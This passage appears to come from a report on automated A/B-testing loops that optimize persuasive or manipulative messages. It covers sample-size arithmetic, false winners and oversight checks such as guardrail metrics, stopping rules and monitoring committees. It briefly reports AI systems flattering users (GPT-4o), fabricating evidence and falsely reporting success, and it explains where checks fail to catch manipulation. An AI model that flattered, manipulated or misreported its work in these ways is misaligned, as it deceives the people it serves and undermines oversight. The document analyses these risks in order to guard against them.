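- **Months.** Members of r/changemyview learned about the University of Zurich's AI comments roughly five months after the first ones appeared.
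- **Years.** Facebook altered news feeds in January 2012, and the public found out from a journal article 29 months later. Meta's settlement over harm to children came after teenagers had used its platforms for many years.

People noticed the GPT-4o problem quickly, partly because the flattery was obvious and reached a huge number of users at once. A chatbot that misleads only 2% of its users would attract fewer complaints, and those users might not realize they had been misled. These cases include only problems that somebody eventually discovered, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

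Some harm appears only after a delay. A borrower who accepts a bad loan today may not miss a payment for three months. A loop that updates every hour would complete about 2,200 rounds in that time.

### How many people a test needs

A loop can update every hour only if enough people arrive every hour. Kohavi and colleagues derive the usual rule for how many that is. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

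δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives roughly 16σ²/δ². For a yes/no outcome with an average rate of p, σ² equals p(1 − p), so:

people per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Suppose 5% of people sign up after reading the old message and 5.5% after reading the new one. Then the average rate p is 0.0525, the difference δ is 0.005, and each group needs about 32,000 people. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

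| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 17 points, around 50% | 144 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 |
| 5% to 5.5% | 32,000 |
| 5% to 5.25% | 124,000 |
| 5% to 5.05% | 3.1 million |

The first row shows what Wehr and colleagues could have detected by splitting their 288 participants into two groups. The last rows are closer to what companies see in practice. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that website changes typically improve results by less than 1% in relative terms, and that people in the industry would call a rise from 5% to 5.25% a large win.

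#### Who could search quickly for small effects

If each of a service's 500 million weekly users visits once a week at a random time, about 3 million visit every hour. By testing on 1% of them, the service could reach the 64,000 people needed to compare a 5% rate with a 5.5% rate in a little over two hours. It would still have to wait for the outcome, and those two hours might not be typical of the week.

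Ordinary companies are much slower. A shop with 2,000 visitors a day would need 32 days for the same test. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues ran tests on two Norwegian shopping sites for 16 weeks each, with about 2 million users per site.

An outsider could try to recruit participants instead. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Prolific's pool at 200,000 active people, so one such test would use almost a third of them. At AutoCog's rate of 80 cents per participant, the test would cost about $51,000 before fees.

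Fast searches for small effects are therefore mainly open to large platforms, and perhaps to advertisers and senders of mass email who can reach the same audiences. Large effects can be detected with far fewer people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the share of people who signed was 7.5 percentage points higher with the best chatbot instruction than with the worst. Detecting a gap of that size takes at most about 700 people per group, which a university lab or a small campaign group could afford.

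### False winners

Testing many versions produces winners by luck. If each useless version has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the original, the chance of at least one false winner in k independent tests is:

1 − 0.975^k

That is 72% for 50 tests and 92% for 100. A thousand tests of useless versions would produce about 25 false winners.

The share of wins that are false also depends on the tests' power, which is the share of real improvements they detect. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when 10% of ideas work, cutting the power from 80% to 20% raises the share of false wins from 22% to 53%. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) similarly reports that in simulations where 80% of the versions had no effect, up to half of the discoveries were false unless the analysts corrected for the number of tests.

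A lucky result can greatly overstate an effect. A published experiment with 919 website visits found that rounding the corners of square buttons increased clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about 7 million users in total. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

A large platform can eliminate most false winners by retesting every winner. If 1,000 tests yield 80 real wins and 22 false ones, retesting all 102 would confirm about 64 of the real wins and, on average, fewer than one of the false ones. The platform can also set a stricter threshold. Limiting the chance of any false winner in 1,000 tests to about 5% requires roughly three times as many people per test, which is feasible for a social network but difficult for a shop.

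#### Choosing a message without proof

Scientists need to know that an effect is real. A company that only wants more sign-ups can profit from a good guess.

Suppose the company tests 50 messages on 1,000 people each. The average sign-up rate is 5%, and the messages' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring message will look about 1.9 points better than average but will actually be about 0.66 points better. The company will greatly overestimate the message's advantage, but it will still have found a better message than most. The search uses 50,000 people, fewer than a single reliable comparison of 5% with 5.5% would need.

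This works only if messages differ enough in their true rates. If those rates varied by just 0.05 points, the winner's real advantage would average less than 0.01 points. Differences between button corners seem to be about that small. The subject lines in Meta's email experiment seem closer to differing enough, since AI's best version was opened far more often than the best human one. It is harder to say how much manipulative and honest messages differ in ordinary commerce, because companies seldom publish such comparisons.

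### Why the search might win

The simplest argument is that software can write messages faster than people can read them. A reviewer who spends a minute on each message can read 480 in an eight-hour day, and a language model can write that many in minutes.

For fixed messages, however, the number of available test subjects limits how many versions a company can test. If each version goes to 1,000 people, a site with 10,000 visitors a day can test only ten versions a day, which one person could easily read. A platform with 10 million daily users could test 10,000 versions a day, which would take 21 full-time reviewers to read. That is expensive and tedious but possible, so when nobody reads the versions, it is largely because the company has chosen not to pay for review. Chatbots, by contrast, write a new reply each time, and most replies go to only one person, so no staff could read them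 all before they are sent.

Three other premises support the argument, with varying amounts of evidence:

- **Private results.** Companies rarely have to publish what their tests find, so a trick that works in one app can stay in use until customers complain or a regulator demands the records. The Credit Karma case is a documented example.
- **Short-term rewards.** OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that signals such as ratings can favor a harmful version and then approve it in an A/B test.
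- **Simulated search.** A program can try millions of messages on simulated people without any review. Dezfouli and colleagues showed that training on simulated people can produce a program that steers real ones in a simple game. It is still conjecture that the same approach would find powerful manipulative messages, since general simulators are poor at predicting which effects will be large.

The argument also depends on the search finding something harmful that reviewers would otherwise have stopped. Optimized systems have learned to flatter, fabricate evidence and falsely report success, all old tricks that a reviewer would recognize on sight. So there is good evidence that loops can produce unreviewed manipulation, but it is speculation that they will discover techniques nobody would recognize.

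### Why it might not

The cost of human data is a barrier for outsiders, as the sample sizes show. It protects people much less from the services they already use, which get that data almost free.

Small effects slow the search, but its results can still cause harm. A message that persuades an extra 0.5% of people to take an unsuitable loan would add 500,000 borrowers if it reached 100 million people. It is well documented that changes of opinion fade, but that gives little protection to someone who signs a contract the same afternoon.

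Techniques discovered in a simulator or a paid study may transfer poorly to everyday life. In the laboratory, an adversary trained on the wrong model of its targets lost most of its effectiveness, and the chatbot instruction that gained the fewest signatures was among the best at changing opinions. A company that runs its search on its own customers avoids this problem because it tests the message where it intends to use it.

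People may also learn to resist, but in Musaffar and colleagues' trivia experiment they learned too late, and in Chasnov and colleagues' experiment adapting did not protect them. The public may become wary of optimized messages over several years, but that is conjecture, and a loop could adapt to that wariness too.

### Checks that run at the loop's pace

A committee cannot approve a new message every hour. It can set limits in advance, and software can then enforce them in every round.

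#### Approving the objective and design space

An ethics board or a company's own reviewers can approve what the loop may maximize and which messages it may use. For the lender in the earlier example, they might require the loop to maximize loans that borrowers repay and to fill a fixed template with facts about the price. This would rule out the false deadline before the search began, and one review would cover any number of rounds.

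The method misses harm that falls within the approved limits. A truthful offer that uses only approved words can still exploit someone if it arrives on the day their rent is due, so reviewers would also have to restrict timing and targeting. Free conversation is even harder to limit, because nobody can list all the acceptable sentences in advance.

AutoCog's fixed limits on experiments show that automatic checks are practical for a narrow task. But its check on whether an experiment can distinguish two theories does not always stop an experiment that fails. Jagadish and colleagues allow each agent up to three experiments with up to four statistics each, and if none passes, the software runs the last one anyway. The worst result there is an uninformative experiment, but a safety check would have to stop the loop if nothing passed.

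#### Guardrail metrics

Guardrails can catch side effects that were recorded but not rewarded, such as refunds, complaints and cancellations. Large companies already use them routinely. *SQR* (2018) describes experiments in which staff closely watch more than 100 metrics. It also describes a procedure that gives a new version to a larger share of users only while the estimated risk stays low.

Watching so many metrics causes false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a change with no effect would appear to affect about five of 100 metrics. *SQR* uses a correction that limits the proportion of false alarms, but any such correction makes real harm harder to detect.

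Rare harm is especially easy to miss. Suppose the new message raises the refund rate from 1% to 1.1%. Measuring sign-ups takes 32,000 people per group, but a test of that size has only about a 24% chance of detecting the increase in refunds. An 80% chance would take about 166,000 people per group, so a loop that stops when it has enough data on sign-ups will usually stop too soon to detect the increase.

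*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proposes a decision rule that partly addresses this. It combines tests of whether the main results improved, whether any metric deteriorated, and whether the guardrails are "non-inferior", meaning that they have not worsened by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Requiring non-inferiority makes a lack of data count against the new version, but it also slows the loop.

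#### Stopping rules and monitoring committees

A stopping rule determines when a test should end early. It has to allow for repeated looks at the data, because each look is another chance of a false positive. Checking the data five times at even intervals, using the usual 5% threshold each time, raises the overall chance of a false positive to about 14%.

*Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) compares three rules on 345 real experiments from one month:

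| Rule for stopping early | Versions it would launch | Of these, not real improvements at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold on the current estimate | 78 | 50 (64%) |
| Statistical test designed for continuous checking | 32 | 17 (53%) |
| Predicted chance of final success | 26 | 8 (31%) |

The last rule estimates how likely the experiment is to succeed if it runs to the end. It abandons the version being tested when that probability falls below 10% and launches it when the probability passes 90%. This screens out many versions that only did well by chance, but it would still launch a deceptive message that really increased sales.

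Large clinical trials of risky treatments normally add human judgment through an independent monitoring committee, which examines results by treatment group while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it if patients are being harmed. The people running the trial usually don't see these results, so their hopes are less likely to influence the decision.

A similar committee for a closed loop could look for harm concentrated in one group, or read the winning messages and ask why they work. The loop would also need an automatic pause, because if the committee met every three months, an hourly loop would complete thousands of rounds between meetings. The software could stop whenever complaints passed a limit, or after every 10,000 participants, and wait for permission to continue. None of the persuasion or engagement experiments described earlier reports a committee of this kind. Explore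 Science came closest among the automated studies, with two people monitoring participants' messages during data collection.

#### Penalizing changes in what people want

Some systems can raise their reward by changing the user. A news app might make its readers' interests narrower because narrow interests are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting such changes and subtracting a penalty for them during training. In simplified form:

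reward = engagement − λ × departure from a trusted baseline

The baseline is a set of preference changes the designers consider safe, such as an estimate of how people's interests would develop without steering. A larger λ makes the system more cautious. In experiments with simulated users, the penalty reduced manipulative shifts, and the system still produced engagement.

The penalty could catch slow changes that no single recommendation would reveal. It would miss the lender's false deadline, which gets someone to act without changing what they want. It also depends on a model that can infer preferences from behavior, and on someone's judgment about which changes are safe. An educational app, for example, ought to change people's interests. Tests on simulated users cannot show whether the model's estimates would be accurate enough for real users.

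#### Complete logs

A complete log like AutoCog's would let an investigator reconstruct a commercial loop's search and check whether the objective changed during the run. Such a log helps only if someone has the authority and time to examine it, or if software checks it during the run.

The records of these searches could also be misused. Jagadish and colleagues point out that another researcher or AI agent could use AutoCog's record to resume the search where it ended. A leaked log from a search for manipulative messages would likewise let someone else continue that search without repeating the failed attempts. Companies could reduce this risk by giving auditors the full record under supervision and publishing only a summary.

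#### Controls at recruitment platforms

Recruitment platforms can stop a study before it reaches anyone, whatever country the researcher is in. Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* permits deception only when the method requires it. Researchers must restrict such studies to people who have said they are comfortable with deception, and must tell participants the truth afterwards, including those who leave early. Prolific bans even pretending to collect identifying information, as in a fake identity check. It also verifies researchers' accounts, can put them on hold, and has a procedure for reporting concerns about participants' welfare.

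These rules exclude some obvious abuses, but many persuasion experiments would pass. Researchers can tell participants that an AI they are talking to is another person. Researchers complete the deception checklist themselves, and under Prolific's instructions, a study that meets every requirement is ready to launch.

Prolific is meanwhile making it easier to automate study launches. In *The complete human evaluation stack, now with MCP*, it promises "No manual study setup" to customers whose AI agents use its connection. The same connection could enforce limits, for example by requiring an approved objective for each series of studies or by pausing an account that launches many near-identical persuasion tests, though Prolific describes neither feature. Such limits would not affect a company that tests messages on its own customers without using a recruitment platform.
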